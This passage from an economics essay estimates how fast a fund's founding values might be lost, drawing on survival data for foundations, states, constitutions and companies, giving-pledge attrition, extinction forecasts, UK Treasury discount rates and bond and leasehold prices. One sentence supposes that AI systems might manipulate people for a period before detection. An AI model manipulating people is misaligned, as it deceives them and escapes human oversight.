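Thorstad is right that assuming a falling hazard requires an argument, but so does assuming a constant one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an argument for a falling hazard that depends on good policy. The four-century figure assumes that nothing will ever make humanity much safer, so a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to overturn it.

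### Why a higher risk can weaken prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that warnings about extinction could backfire, because people who come to believe in a higher risk will become more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it.

The model assumes that every person has the same yearly chance of dying, m, at any age, that humanity has a constant yearly chance of extinction, M, and that people have no other reason to discount. A selfish person multiplies the weight of consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M) for each year of delay. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family of constant size, multiplies it only by 1 − M, because a child replaces each person who dies, but extinction would end every family at once. If m is 1.5% and M is 0.2%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.7% a year and the person who cares about their descendants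 at 0.2%.

Now suppose that people double their estimate of M to 0.4%. A steady benefit that was worth 500 times its yearly value is now worth only 250 times, so long-term investments of every kind look less attractive. This happens even if the actual risk hasn't changed, because people act on what they believe the risk to be. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

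That exception covers most prevention that anyone would want to fund. Permanently halving an annual hazard of 0.4% extends the expected future from 250 years to 500, a gain of 250 years. Halving a hazard of 0.2% would add 500 years, so the measure is worth less when the danger is higher, but its value is still very large. The paradox applies mainly to projects that leave the hazard unchanged, or that guard against a distant danger while people face a nearer one they can't prevent. An unavoidable risk has the same effect in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because it raises the planner's discount rate and so reduces spending on safety.

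An earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), considers what happens if growth keeps making the world more dangerous. In one version, the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to it each year. In another, the hazard rises towards an upper limit. Both imply eventual extinction because the hazard never falls.

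### Would a rich society pay to keep its values?

Hazards add up the same way for any total and permanent loss, including a loss of values. The argument for speed also applies to a loss of values if the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology. For example, AI systems might be able to manipulate people for a period before anyone can detect the manipulation, and it would be better for that period to be short.

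The economic reason for the hazard to fall applies less well to a change of values than to extinction. A planner spends money to prevent extinction because everyone would lose everything. After a change of values, people may be healthy and rich and prefer their own values to the old ones. How much a society will spend to prevent such a change depends on how much it thinks it would lose, which may be far less than the founder thinks.

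Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a rough idea of how much the size of the loss matters. Suppose the hazard of value compromise follows their formula with the same figures, but society thinks a compromise would destroy only a tenth of the future's value. Society then starts spending on protection about 70 years later than it would if the risk were extinction. The hazard climbs to about 0.7% a year before it starts to fall, and the chance that the values last indefinitely is about 13% instead of 65%.

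If society sees no loss at all, it never pays for protection. The hazard then grows by 2% a year from about 0.1%, almost exactly as in the earlier example of a rising hazard. The founder's values would therefore have a 7% chance of lasting 200 years.

People usually notice when a faction seizes an institution or a thief empties its accounts, and a richer society can afford better courts and auditors to prevent it. Gradual drift is harder to recognise as a loss, and so harder to prevent in this way. Suppose each generation moves away from its parents' values by an amount the parents would count as a 5% loss. After eight generations, or about 200 years, a founder would have lost about a third of what mattered to them. But no generation would have foreseen a loss of more than 5%, and each would want to protect its own values, not the founder's.

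A rich society that expects to learn morally might even pay for faster change, and a founder who hopes for moral learning might approve. Wealth gives people more power to shape their values, but whether they use that power to preserve their old values depends on what they want by then.

For the same reason, the stable states that Shulman describes would not necessarily protect a founder's values. AI systems that enforce treaties for billions of years could bring the risk of extinction close to zero. They might also lock in values, but these would be the values of the people who set up the system. If that happened in 2150, the values behind a fund started in 2026 would already have been exposed to 124 years of possible drift.

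## What the records of foundations, states and constitutions show

Most of the hazard rates for value compromise used so far were invented for illustration, but historical records supply real ones. They can also show whether old institutions fail more often than young ones, and whether institutions of every age fail more often now than they used to. Their main weakness is that most give only the year an institution ended, not which values it still held.

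### Half a per cent a year

Philip Trammell, co-author of the growth model discussed above, took what he called a "cursory look" at foundations and other institutions set up over roughly the past thousand years. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that, by his "very tentative" estimate, those with fairly well-defined values and an explicit aim of lasting had lost their values or their money at a rate of 0.5% a year. Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks to civilisation, gives the same figure for the yearly chance that a nation ceases to exist. At that rate, an institution has a 61% chance of lasting one century and a 37% chance of lasting two.

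The agreement may be a coincidence. A charity can outlive the country it started in, or abandon its purpose while the country stays stable.

Seizure of assets seems to explain little of the 0.5%. The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2018*, by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, covers 23 major countries from 1900 to 2018. Two of them, Russia and China, expropriated investors nationwide in that time. That is about 0.07% a year if every country counts equally, and 0.05% if larger stock markets count for more. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.27%. Both seizures followed communist revolutions in relatively poor countries, so investors may have had some warning.

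The count leaves out smaller countries, such as Cuba, and seizures aimed at a single owner, which may be the likelier danger for a charity. But doubling 0.05% to allow for these gives only 0.1% a year. If this rate and Trammell's figure are both about right, most failures happened while the institution still had its money.

### The dispute over 2% a year

A much higher estimate comes from a discussion under the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* One participant doubted that a fund set up to give money away later would run a 2% yearly risk of being lost or misused. Another replied that a rate below 2% would be lower than any achieved before, excluding governments, businesses and other groups that serve their own members' interests. The second participant was thinking of charities with clear founding values and religious groups with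 explicit creeds and rules of succession, and thought it better to look at mission-driven organisations of all kinds because very few foundations are a hundred years old.

When asked to clarify, the respondent said that the 2% referred to value drift, not seizure. The figure is a yearly rate of loss, converted from the share of resources that would still serve the founders' original mission after 100 years. At 2% a year, that share is about 14%.

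This differs slightly from what Trammell estimated. An institution that survives but spends most of its money on something new may count as a success in a list of survivors and as a large loss in the replier's measure. If 61% of institutions lasted a century, and the survivors spent 22% of their money as the founders intended, both figures would be correct. The replier's measure is more useful to a founder because it already includes partial losses. Neither figure comes from a survival study.

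The participant who expected a lower rate argued that precise values, such as those of classical utilitarianism, are easy to write into a charter and make it easier to recognise successors who share them. Trustees could choose those successors carefully and spread the money over several countries. Another participant replied that many past institutions had taken similar precautions, and thought it unlikely, though not implausible, that new funds could cut the rate to about a tenth of its historical level. This would be especially hard for small donors, who may not attract a dedicated successor.

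### Franklin's trusts, measured against his own forecast

The same participant mentioned Benjamin Franklin's loans to apprentices as an aim that depended too much on the conditions of its time. His trusts are useful evidence because he wrote down what he expected. According to his will, each £1,000 would grow to £131,000 in a century at 5% interest. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years, by which time it would have grown to £4,061,000.

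By 1890 Boston's fund had reached 57% of Franklin's forecast and Philadelphia's 18%. That is equivalent to losing 0.6% a year in Boston and 1.7% a year in Philadelphia. Unpaid loans and bad luck account for some of this, so neither figure measures value compromise alone. Still, the two funds had the same founder, rules and starting date, and Philadelphia's annual loss was about three times Boston's. Franklin could have learned little about either fund from an average for all foundations.

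Besides the later changes of purpose already described, Boston put its first century's money into a trade school, which opened in 1908. Nobody could make young artisans want the loans, and the courts mainly protected the capital and the timetable. Franklin's descendants sued for the Philadelphia money in the 1890s and lost, and Massachusetts's highest court later refused to let the Boston trust end before its 200 years were up.

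How a survey classifies the Boston and Philadelphia funds depends on its definition of success. Both count as successes if the money only had to last, but neither does if it had to be lent to married apprentices. If the money had to help young people into useful work, Boston would probably count as a success and Philadelphia would be a borderline case.

American law still tends to protect a foundation's money better than its founder's intended use. Galle (2016) explains in *Pay It Forward?* that state law requires managers to respect a donor's wish for the money to last forever. More than a dozen states presume that managers have failed in this duty if they spend more than about 7% of the assets in a year. Galle argues that delaying spending makes the money fit society's needs less well. If so, the pressure on trustees to reinterpret their charter should grow as the charter ages.

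### Do states grow frail with age?

Researchers have records of enough states to test whether the risk of ending rises with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) used survival analysis, which compares the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had lasted that long. They found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state's formation and then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that this pattern appeared in two separate datasets, one of 324 states and one of 291 polities.

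Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) contrasts this levelling-off with human mortality, which keeps doubling with age. The difference matters a great deal for a discount rate. Suppose the hazard climbs steadily from 0.2% to 0.8% a year over two centuries and then stays there. The chance of surviving 200 years is 37%, the same as at a constant 0.5%, but the chance of surviving 400 years is 7% instead of 14%. That is a serious reduction, but the yearly hazard never exceeds 0.8%, whereas in the earlier example it passed 5% in year 200.

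An earlier study, Arbesman (2011), found no ageing in 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, which a constant hazard produces. The average lifetime was about 220 years, which implies a hazard of about 0.45% a year. According to the draft essay *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, Sandberg has found the same pattern in other datasets of civilisations.

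The two results are closer than they look. The gamma and log-normal distributions both fitted Arbesman's data better than the exponential, which Arbesman preferred because it needs only one parameter. A gamma distribution can describe a hazard that rises and then levels off, which is the pattern Scheffer and colleagues found. With only 41 empires, it is hard to distinguish that pattern from a constant hazard.

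Both studies depend on what counts as an end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the larger collection from which the 324 states come. In it, an end may be a complete collapse, a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire, or merely a new dynasty taking over in China. A founder would want to treat these very differently. Kemp left out 30 polities with contested dates or doubtful statehood, including the Papal States and the Venetian Empire. Both lasted a very long time, so leaving out such cases could make old states look more fragile than they were.

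The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States provide some direct evidence of ageing. They had crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. In the earlier formula for reversible losses, slower recovery means a falling repair rate, which lowers the chance that values are intact even if new losses become no more frequent.

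The newest work on empires reaches a gloomier conclusion with weaker evidence. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, model the territory x of an empire with the equation

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − exp(αt))

where t is the number of years since the empire's peak, r is its basic rate of expansion and α is the growth rate of its administrative burden. Before the peak t is negative, so the empire grows. Afterwards it loses a larger share of its remaining territory each year. For Britain α is about 7% a year. Roman and colleagues compare this with the growth of the Colonial Service from roughly 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5–7% a year.

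The curve fits all fourteen empires they examined, but every one had declined, so the sample could not have shown that some empires avoid decline. They also smoothed the data by removing sudden drops, which they attributed to how historians record territory. One of these was the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil did become independent in 1822, and a hazard rate is supposed to measure sudden losses of that kind.

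### Constitutions

A constitution resembles a founder's charter more than a state does, because it sets out values in writing and is meant to bind people who had no part in drafting it. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) recorded 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 suspended and 192 were still in force. They counted a constitution as ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following the constitution's amendment procedure.

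Half of all constitutions end by age 18, and only 19% reach 50. The average risk of ending is therefore about 3.9% a year up to age 18 and 3.0% from then until 50. The risk peaks near ages 10 and 35 and does not clearly subside until almost 50. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009) quotes a later analysis by the same researchers, which finds a single peak of 2.7% at age 15 and a fall to 2% by age 50. Those levels look too low, because the researchers' own book reports that only half of constitutions live past 19, which requires an average risk of 3.6% a year. In both analyses, the risk eventually falls with age, unlike the risk for premodern states.

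Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years if it is easy to amend and a 13% chance if it is hard to amend. These chances correspond to average hazards of 0.7% and 4.1% a year. Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014, and The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life to the ease of changing it. By then, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, though many of the others had been written less than a century earlier.

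A founder can't simply copy this, since a charter that lasts because trustees keep amending it may end up protecting different values. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutional texts on 92 features. After a year with amendments, a constitution's features correlate at 0.98 with those it had before, where 1 is a perfect match. A replacement correlates at 0.53 with its predecessor. A year with amendments therefore changes a text much less than a replacement does, but about thirty such years could, very roughly, change it as much.

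The 0.53 also shows that replacement is far from a total loss. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, but its governments were authoritarian throughout by the researchers' measure, so the values persisted even though the documents did not. Chile kept Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with major amendments, after his dictatorship gave way to democracy, so the document outlasted its original values.

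### Companies

Companies have the shortest lives and the best data. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009. It reports a nearly constant hazard of 5.8% a year, whatever a firm's age, and a typical half-life of about a decade.

Most of these "deaths" were not failures in the ordinary sense. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of them, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. Counting only that 8% would reduce the hazard to just under 0.5% a year, which happens to match Trammell's figure. That rate is too low as a measure of failure, though, because another 28% of the deaths had unspecified causes. A merger also leaves it unclear whether the firm's values survived, since the new owner may keep its aims or quickly drop them.

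Leaving out surviving firms can overstate the hazard. Daepp and colleagues estimated it at about 10% a year when they looked only at firms that had both appeared and disappeared by 2009, but at 5.8% when they included firms that still existed.

Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, report a different shape, in which a company's risk of ending falls for the first 20 to 30 years and then rises exponentially, as it does for people. Their evidence for the rise comes from 53 companies that had left the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms on the London stock market. All 53 had ended, and leaving out the survivors makes old companies look more fragile than they are. The evidence for the early fall is much stronger, because each of the recent groups of start-ups they followed had over 500,000 firms.

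### Which failure rate applies to a fund?

The records give yearly rates that differ by a factor of about a hundred:

| Record | Yearly rate of failure | Chance of lasting 200 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide expropriation, 23 countries | 0.05–0.07% | 87–90% |
| Ancient empires | 0.45% | 40% |
| Institutions with defined purposes (Trammell) | 0.5% | 37% |
| Charities and religious groups (the disputed figure) | 2% | 2% |
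| National constitutions, first 50 years | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Listed North American companies | 5.8% | 1 in 110,000 |

Only the rate for expropriation is near zero in the sense used here, but much of the spread comes from differences in how failure is defined. A new constitution often keeps about half of the old one, and a merger may preserve nearly everything, so the rates at the bottom of the table exaggerate the loss. The rates for institutions that were meant to last may well be too low, because historians remember the ones that lasted.

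That bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 charities began in 1526 and each had a 1% yearly chance of failing. About seven would still exist today. A historian who knew of all seven, but found records of only one in twenty of the failures, would count seven survivors among 57 charities and infer a yearly failure rate of about 0.4%. Trammell's 0.5% is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1% or more, depending on how many failed institutions the quick survey missed.

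For a well-run fund with a clear purpose, a rate of 0.5% to 2% a year seems a reasonable starting point. Justifying 0.5% would require good records of failed institutions, which nobody has yet assembled. The 2% figure depends on a strict view of what the founder wanted.

### Old institutions and a more dangerous world

Whether the rate will rise is a separate question, and age is only one possible cause. An institution may weaken as its rules pile up and its founders die, or the world may become more dangerous for institutions of every age. A new fund will face both risks, since it grows older as the calendar advances. Trustees could address the first by moving the money to a newly created institution every century, but the new institution would be just as exposed to the second.

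Records arranged by age can also be misleading, because the weakest institutions fail first. The measured risk then falls with age even if no institution becomes safer, as the effective rate did in Weitzman's and Sozou's calculations. This may explain some of the decline in risk for older constitutions. It also strengthens the case that states age, since their measured risk rose for two centuries even though the weakest were failing throughout. The later levelling-off might mean that states stop ageing, or that further ageing and the loss of weak states roughly cancel out.

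A state may also last by giving up what it stood for. According to the University of Exeter's account of the study, some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but they "had to reinvent themselves in the process." A founder who wanted the original values to last would count many of these societies as failures.

### Evidence from times of fast change

The premodern records have almost no bearing on rapid technological change, because technology changed slowly throughout the periods they cover. The steadiest of them is a list of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that their reigns ended at a constant rate throughout, with a half-life of ten years, or about 7% a year. An institution whose direction depended on one ruler therefore faced frequent handovers, but they became no more frequent over time.

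Constitutions are more informative, since the data run from 1789 to 2006. They lasted 21 years on average up to the First World War and have lasted 12 since then. The decline remains when Elkins and colleagues account for wars, coups, changes of regime, the age and wealth of the state, and the design of the constitution. Constitutions from 1919 to 1944 were more fragile than earlier ones, and those adopted after 1945 were more fragile still.

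A fall from 21 years to 12 implies that the yearly risk rose by about 75%. World output has grown roughly twice as fast since the First World War as it did in the century before, so a constant risk per economic doubling would have roughly doubled the yearly risk, which is not far from the implied increase. But with only two periods to compare, almost anything else that changed around 1918 could explain the increase equally well. The study doesn't measure technological change, but it does argue that a rigid constitution may serve well when technology changes slowly and badly when it changes fast, and it notes that 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution dealt with railways and telegraphs.

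Constitutions last 32 years on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but only about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. This is evidence against the idea that advanced technology by itself destroys constitutions, since rich countries should then have done worst. The pattern fits better with the idea that wealth helps pay for stability, although stability may also have helped make these countries rich.

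The clearest sign that the world is becoming more dangerous for everyone at once comes from American companies. Boston Consulting Group's *Die Another Day* (2015), which covers about 35,000 listed firms, found that the risk of leaving the stock market had grown for companies of all sizes and ages. A company's age made no difference to this risk until the 2000s. But the figures come partly from Compustat, a database that Daepp and colleagues also used and found to contain suspiciously few company deaths before 1975, so some of the apparent rise may reflect missing records. Even if the rise is real, it includes many mergers, which are weak evidence of whether a charity would keep its purpose.

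If the trend for constitutions did apply to a fund, its hazard would grow by about 0.6% a year, far more slowly than the 2% in the earlier example. If the hazard started at 0.5% and grew at that pace, the fund would have a 16% chance of keeping its purpose for 200 years, compared with 37% if the hazard stayed constant. The average discount rate over the period would be about 0.9%. This calculation assumes that change continues at roughly the pace of the past two centuries, when world output never grew at close to 30% a year for long.

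## Surveys, forecasts, official rates and market prices

People form opinions and set prices with the future in mind, so both can reflect technology that does not exist yet, unlike the records of past institutions. But most surveys and prices concern something related to value compromise, such as a lapsed pledge, human extinction or the return on a bond, rather than value compromise itself.

### Givers who stop giving

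The best data on value change in individuals come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A common estimate is that roughly 10% of committed people in the movement lapse each year. This estimate rests mainly on three sources, which measure changes in values only indirectly, by tracking whether people stay involved or keep giving.

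One estimate comes from an informal count of personal contacts. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* covers only people the author met during a first year in the movement, who had identified with it for at least six months, had taken some action such as signing a pledge, and had stayed in touch. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, reports that of 22 people whose commitment was comparable to giving away 10% of their income, 8 were still at that level five years later, and 9 of 16 people at the 50% level had stayed there. Across both groups, about 15% left their level each year, but most of those who left the 50% group only dropped to 10%. About two of the 16 gave up altogether.

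About 1,500 people took the movement's own survey in 2014, but only 885 respondents to the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014. That suggests a loss of about 12% a year, if everyone who stopped answering had also stopped caring. In the 2018 survey, about 60% of people who had signed a giving pledge reported keeping it. Todd thinks the true share was probably higher, at around 73%, with a plausible range of 45% to 88%.

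Todd's other samples show much lower losses among people with closer ties to the movement. Of 69 people on the attendance list for a weekend retreat in 2014, about 10 had dropped out six years later. None of the 14 staff and only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out. But with only 14 staff, having no losses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5% a year. Many of the staff also earned their living in the movement, which gave them a reason to stay whatever they believed.

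Overall, Todd estimates that 10% of the most engaged people and 40% of pledgers with no other involvement are lost over the first five years, or about 2% and 10% a year. The common estimate therefore fits only the least engaged group. Todd assumes that the movement itself survives, and the estimates predate the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors.

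A newer and much larger dataset comes from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to the share of pledgers who record any donation in a given year:

| Years since pledging | Share recording a donation | Fall over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
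| 0 | 59% | – |
| 1 | 44% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 18% |
| 3 | 32% | 11% |
| 5 | 29% | 4% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.2% |

The last column shows the fall as a percentage of those still recording. It averages about 13% a year over the first five years, close to the older estimates, and then drops to almost zero. Extending the early rate over a whole career would badly underestimate how many people keep giving. So far, recent groups of pledgers follow similar curves, so newer members do not seem to lapse faster than older ones did.

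The curve may flatten because a loyal core of 28% never stops giving, or because people keep stopping and starting. If 35% of active givers lapsed each year and 13% of lapsed givers resumed, the curve would look exactly the same, because it has the same form as the earlier formula for reversible losses. Only records that follow each person could distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters a lot to a founder, because a loyal core would not need help to keep giving.

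People who don't record a donation may still have made one. About 65% of longer-standing pledgers recorded nothing in 2023. When Giving What We Can surveyed them, only about 10% replied, and 28 of the 48 who did said that they had in fact given. Taken at face value, their answers meant that the organisation was missing almost $25 million in donations. Whitfield found that implausible and followed up 50 people who had ignored the survey. Six of them gave a figure, which was zero in every case, and two more said they had given but named no amount. If the six are typical of those who never replied, only about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. (One sentence in the evaluation reverses this and has 40% not giving.)

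Even a confirmed lapse is weak evidence of value drift, because most people who answered the follow-up either intended to give later or had too little income. But Whitfield reasonably suspects that those who had abandoned the pledge were less likely to answer.

None of these rates can apply directly to a fund. At 10% a year, a fund would have about a one in 1.4 billion chance of lasting 200 years, yet some charities have lasted that long. An institution can replace a trustee who loses interest. The data are more useful for choosing trustees, since people who have already stayed committed for five years seem much less likely to leave than new recruits.

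### What economists recommend

Economists who specialise in discounting disagree most about pure time preference. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 627 potential experts, identified from their publications in leading economics journals, on what an international organisation should assume for projects with effects more than 100 years away. It received 185 sets of numerical answers, a response rate of 30%.

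| Recommendation | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0–8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility | 1 | 1.35 | 0–5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2–5% |
| Discount rate on money | 2% | 2.27% | 0–10% |

The most common answer on pure time preference was zero, and 38% of the experts chose a figure between 0 and 0.1%, more than chose any other narrow range. That is not a majority, and Drupp and colleagues reject the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) claim of a broad consensus for a near-zero rate. The experts agreed more on the rate for discounting money, with more than three quarters finding 2% acceptable.

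The answers may reflect extinction risk as well as ethics. The questionnaire asked for the "rate of societal pure time preference (or utility discount rate)", and an economist who follows the Stern Review could include extinction risk in a utility discount rate. Someone who answered 0.1% may have meant only to account for that risk, with no discounting for time itself. The survey also asked for a single long-run number, so an expert who expected a rising hazard could say so only in the comments.

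Weitzman averaged discount factors to handle uncertainty about facts, so his method does not fully suit the experts' answers, which differ partly because the experts disagree about what matters. A founder who has already rejected pure time preference has no reason to use an average that gives half the weight to people who accept it. In such an average, the 38% of experts who chose 0.1% or less would be enough to give a benefit in 500 years a weight of at least 0.23, equivalent to an average rate of about 0.3% a year.

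### From a forecast to a yearly hazard

Forecasts of catastrophe usually give the total probability up to some date. If p is that probability and n the number of years, the constant hazard that would produce it is

h = −ln(1 − p)/n

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. With p at 0.06 and n at 78, h is 0.0619/78, or about 0.08% a year. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, gave a 1% chance, or about 0.013% a year.

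In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 14%, equivalent to about 0.05% and 0.16% a year. Including disempowerment brings the question closer to value compromise, because disempowered people might survive in a world that no longer serves their values, but the answers do not separate that outcome from extinction. Both sets of forecasts predate the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are a doubtful guide to what the same people would answer now.

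A constant hazard is only one way to reach a given total. Three very different paths all produce the experts' 6% by 2100:

| Path of the hazard from 2022 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Chance of surviving to 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.08% a year | 2.2% | 6% | 87% |
| Starts at 0.03% and grows by 2% a year | 1.2% | 6% | 57% |
| 0.3% a year for 20 years, then zero | 6% | 6% | 94% |

So the 2100 figure alone can't show whether the danger is rising, steady or about to pass. The tournament also included a question about 2050, which can help to tell these paths apart, because the rising and steady paths differ by then and the danger on the third has already passed. Even together, the two figures can't show what happens after 2100, which matters most to the founder of a 200-year fund.

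### The British catastrophe allowance

Some governments publish the components of their official discount rates, and Britain's rate has long included an explicit allowance for catastrophe. Giving What We Can discounts future donations at 3.5%, which was the British rate at the time. It uses 5% as a cautious alternative, and the extra 1.5 percentage points act as a hazard rate for the risk that the organisation itself closes.

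HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) adds 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for expected growth, with η at 1, to get the 3.5% rate. The rate drops to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125 because the Treasury is uncertain about the future values of these components. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials also had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. The rate in that calculation starts at 3% and falls in steps to 0.86% after year 300, which is still well above a near-zero rate.

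For effects on health and life, the Treasury left out growth and used a rate of 1.5%, falling to about 1.07% after 75 years. This is the nearest British equivalent to a discount rate on wellbeing. The catastrophe allowance makes up 1 percentage point of the initial rate. It covers unpredictable disruptions such as natural disasters, along with a small premium because public projects tend to bring the most benefit when people are already well off. The Treasury did not mean it as a yearly chance of extinction.

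The Treasury had already commissioned an independent review, which reported in June 2026. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommended keeping the 1% but using it only as a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy, and including obsolescence in the forecast of each project's benefits.

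Their treatment of disasters shows why a single catastrophe term is confusing: different disasters can move the discount rate in opposite directions. They subtract 0.5 percentage points for the chance of a severe economic collapse, because survivors would be poor and anything saved for them would be especially valuable. Extinction risk raises the rate. Value compromise can raise or lower it, depending on whether the people who inherit a fund would use it for something the founder values.

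For extinction and lock-in, Freeman and Groom recommend real options methods instead of a discount rate. These methods put a value on keeping a choice open until the decision-maker knows more. Suppose a government could adopt an irreversible policy now or wait ten years to learn whether later generations would regret it. Waiting has a value that adjusting the discount rate cannot capture, because the benefit comes from being able to change course. This agrees with the earlier argument that a planner should model a risk explicitly if choices affect it.

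Freeman and Groom propose a rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. After that they would stop using a standard rate, because small errors in it compound into enormous differences. They would discount projects that protect society in a crisis, such as pandemic preparedness, at 1.5%, falling to 0.75%. The research centre CETEx had urged the Treasury to set pure time preference at zero, but Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion.

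The government has since cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026) and changed its approach to discounting in the October 2026 update of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), its guide to judging public projects.

American guidance has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, adopted a main rate of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. An executive order of January 2025 withdrew that guidance and restored the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects the return to ordinary savers, and the 7% rate reflects the return on private capital before tax. At 7%, a benefit in 200 years counts for roughly a millionth of the same benefit today. The 2003 version allows an additional test with a lower rate when a rule affects later generations, but it has no term for a change in their values.

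### What buyers pay for the distant future

Some houses in Britain and Singapore come with leases of 99 to 999 years, while others are freehold, so the buyer owns them forever. The difference in price between a 100-year lease and a freehold is what buyers will pay today to own a house from year 100 onwards. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015) that 100-year leases cost 10% to 15% less than otherwise identical freeholds.

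If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at r, the share of a freehold's value that comes from rents after year 100 is exp(−100(r − g)). If a 100-year leasehold sells for 10% to 15% less than a freehold, r therefore exceeds g by about 2 percentage points. If buyers expect real rents to grow by about 0.5% a year, they discount distant rents at about 2.5%. Giglio and colleagues put the rate below 2.6%.

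This is low for a risky asset like housing, and it shows that ordinary buyers value years they will not live to see. It also limits how much they can fear losing the property. If r − g is 2%, an added confiscation risk of 2% a year would cut the price difference from 13.5% to 1.8%. But an added risk of 0.1% a year would cut it only to 12.2%, well within the range that Giglio and colleagues found. Leasehold prices can therefore rule out a widespread fear of large-scale confiscation, but they can't distinguish a near-zero risk from none.

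Market prices contain even less information about value drift. A house is useful to its occupants whatever their values, so its price does not fall because the owner's great-grandchildren may have a different religion. A buyer who expects to sell in ten years only needs someone else to want the house then.

### Interest rates and transformative AI

Government bonds that protect investors against inflation give a cleaner measure of the return on safe savings. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that these returns should show whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that either causes explosive economic growth or kills everyone. People who expect to become vastly richer or to die have little or no reason to save, so they would save less and borrow more, which would raise real interest rates. Because long-term rates were low, Chow and colleagues concluded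 that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

The argument is sound, but only a fairly large probability would have a noticeable effect on bond yields. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within 20 years, AI will make a bond useless to them, either because they will be dead or because they will have unlimited wealth. They will pay about 10% less for a 20-year bond, which raises its annual yield by about 0.5 percentage points. Yields can easily move that much for other reasons.

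In The Business Times' *US Fed's Waller says safety premium for Treasuries is gone* (2026), Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, attributes rising yields to worries about government debt and to AI companies competing for capital to build infrastructure. AI can therefore push up interest rates even if investors expect neither utopia nor extinction. Waller also sees growing evidence that investors no longer accept a lower return for the safety of US government debt, which would raise yields even if nobody's view of the future had changed.

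The causes of a yield can't be inferred from its level alone. Suppose η is 1.25. A real yield of 2% is then consistent with people having a pure time preference of 0.1% and expecting growth of about 1.5%, or having a time preference of 1.5% and expecting growth of 0.4%. Adding an extinction risk to the formula introduces another unknown, with no additional market price from which to estimate it.

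The pattern across maturities is slightly more informative. Freeman and Groom give real yields on British government bonds in June 2026 of 1.7% for 10 years, 2.2% for 20 and 30 years, and 2.0% for 40. Each yield is an average over the whole period, so the implied rates are about 2.7% for the second decade, 2.2% for the third and 1.4% for the fourth. (Rounding could shift the last figure by about a third of a percentage point.) If investors feared a steadily rising risk of extinction, and nothing else changed, the later rates should be higher. But pension funds' demand for very long bonds, or an expectation of slower growth, could push down the later rates and hide such a fear.

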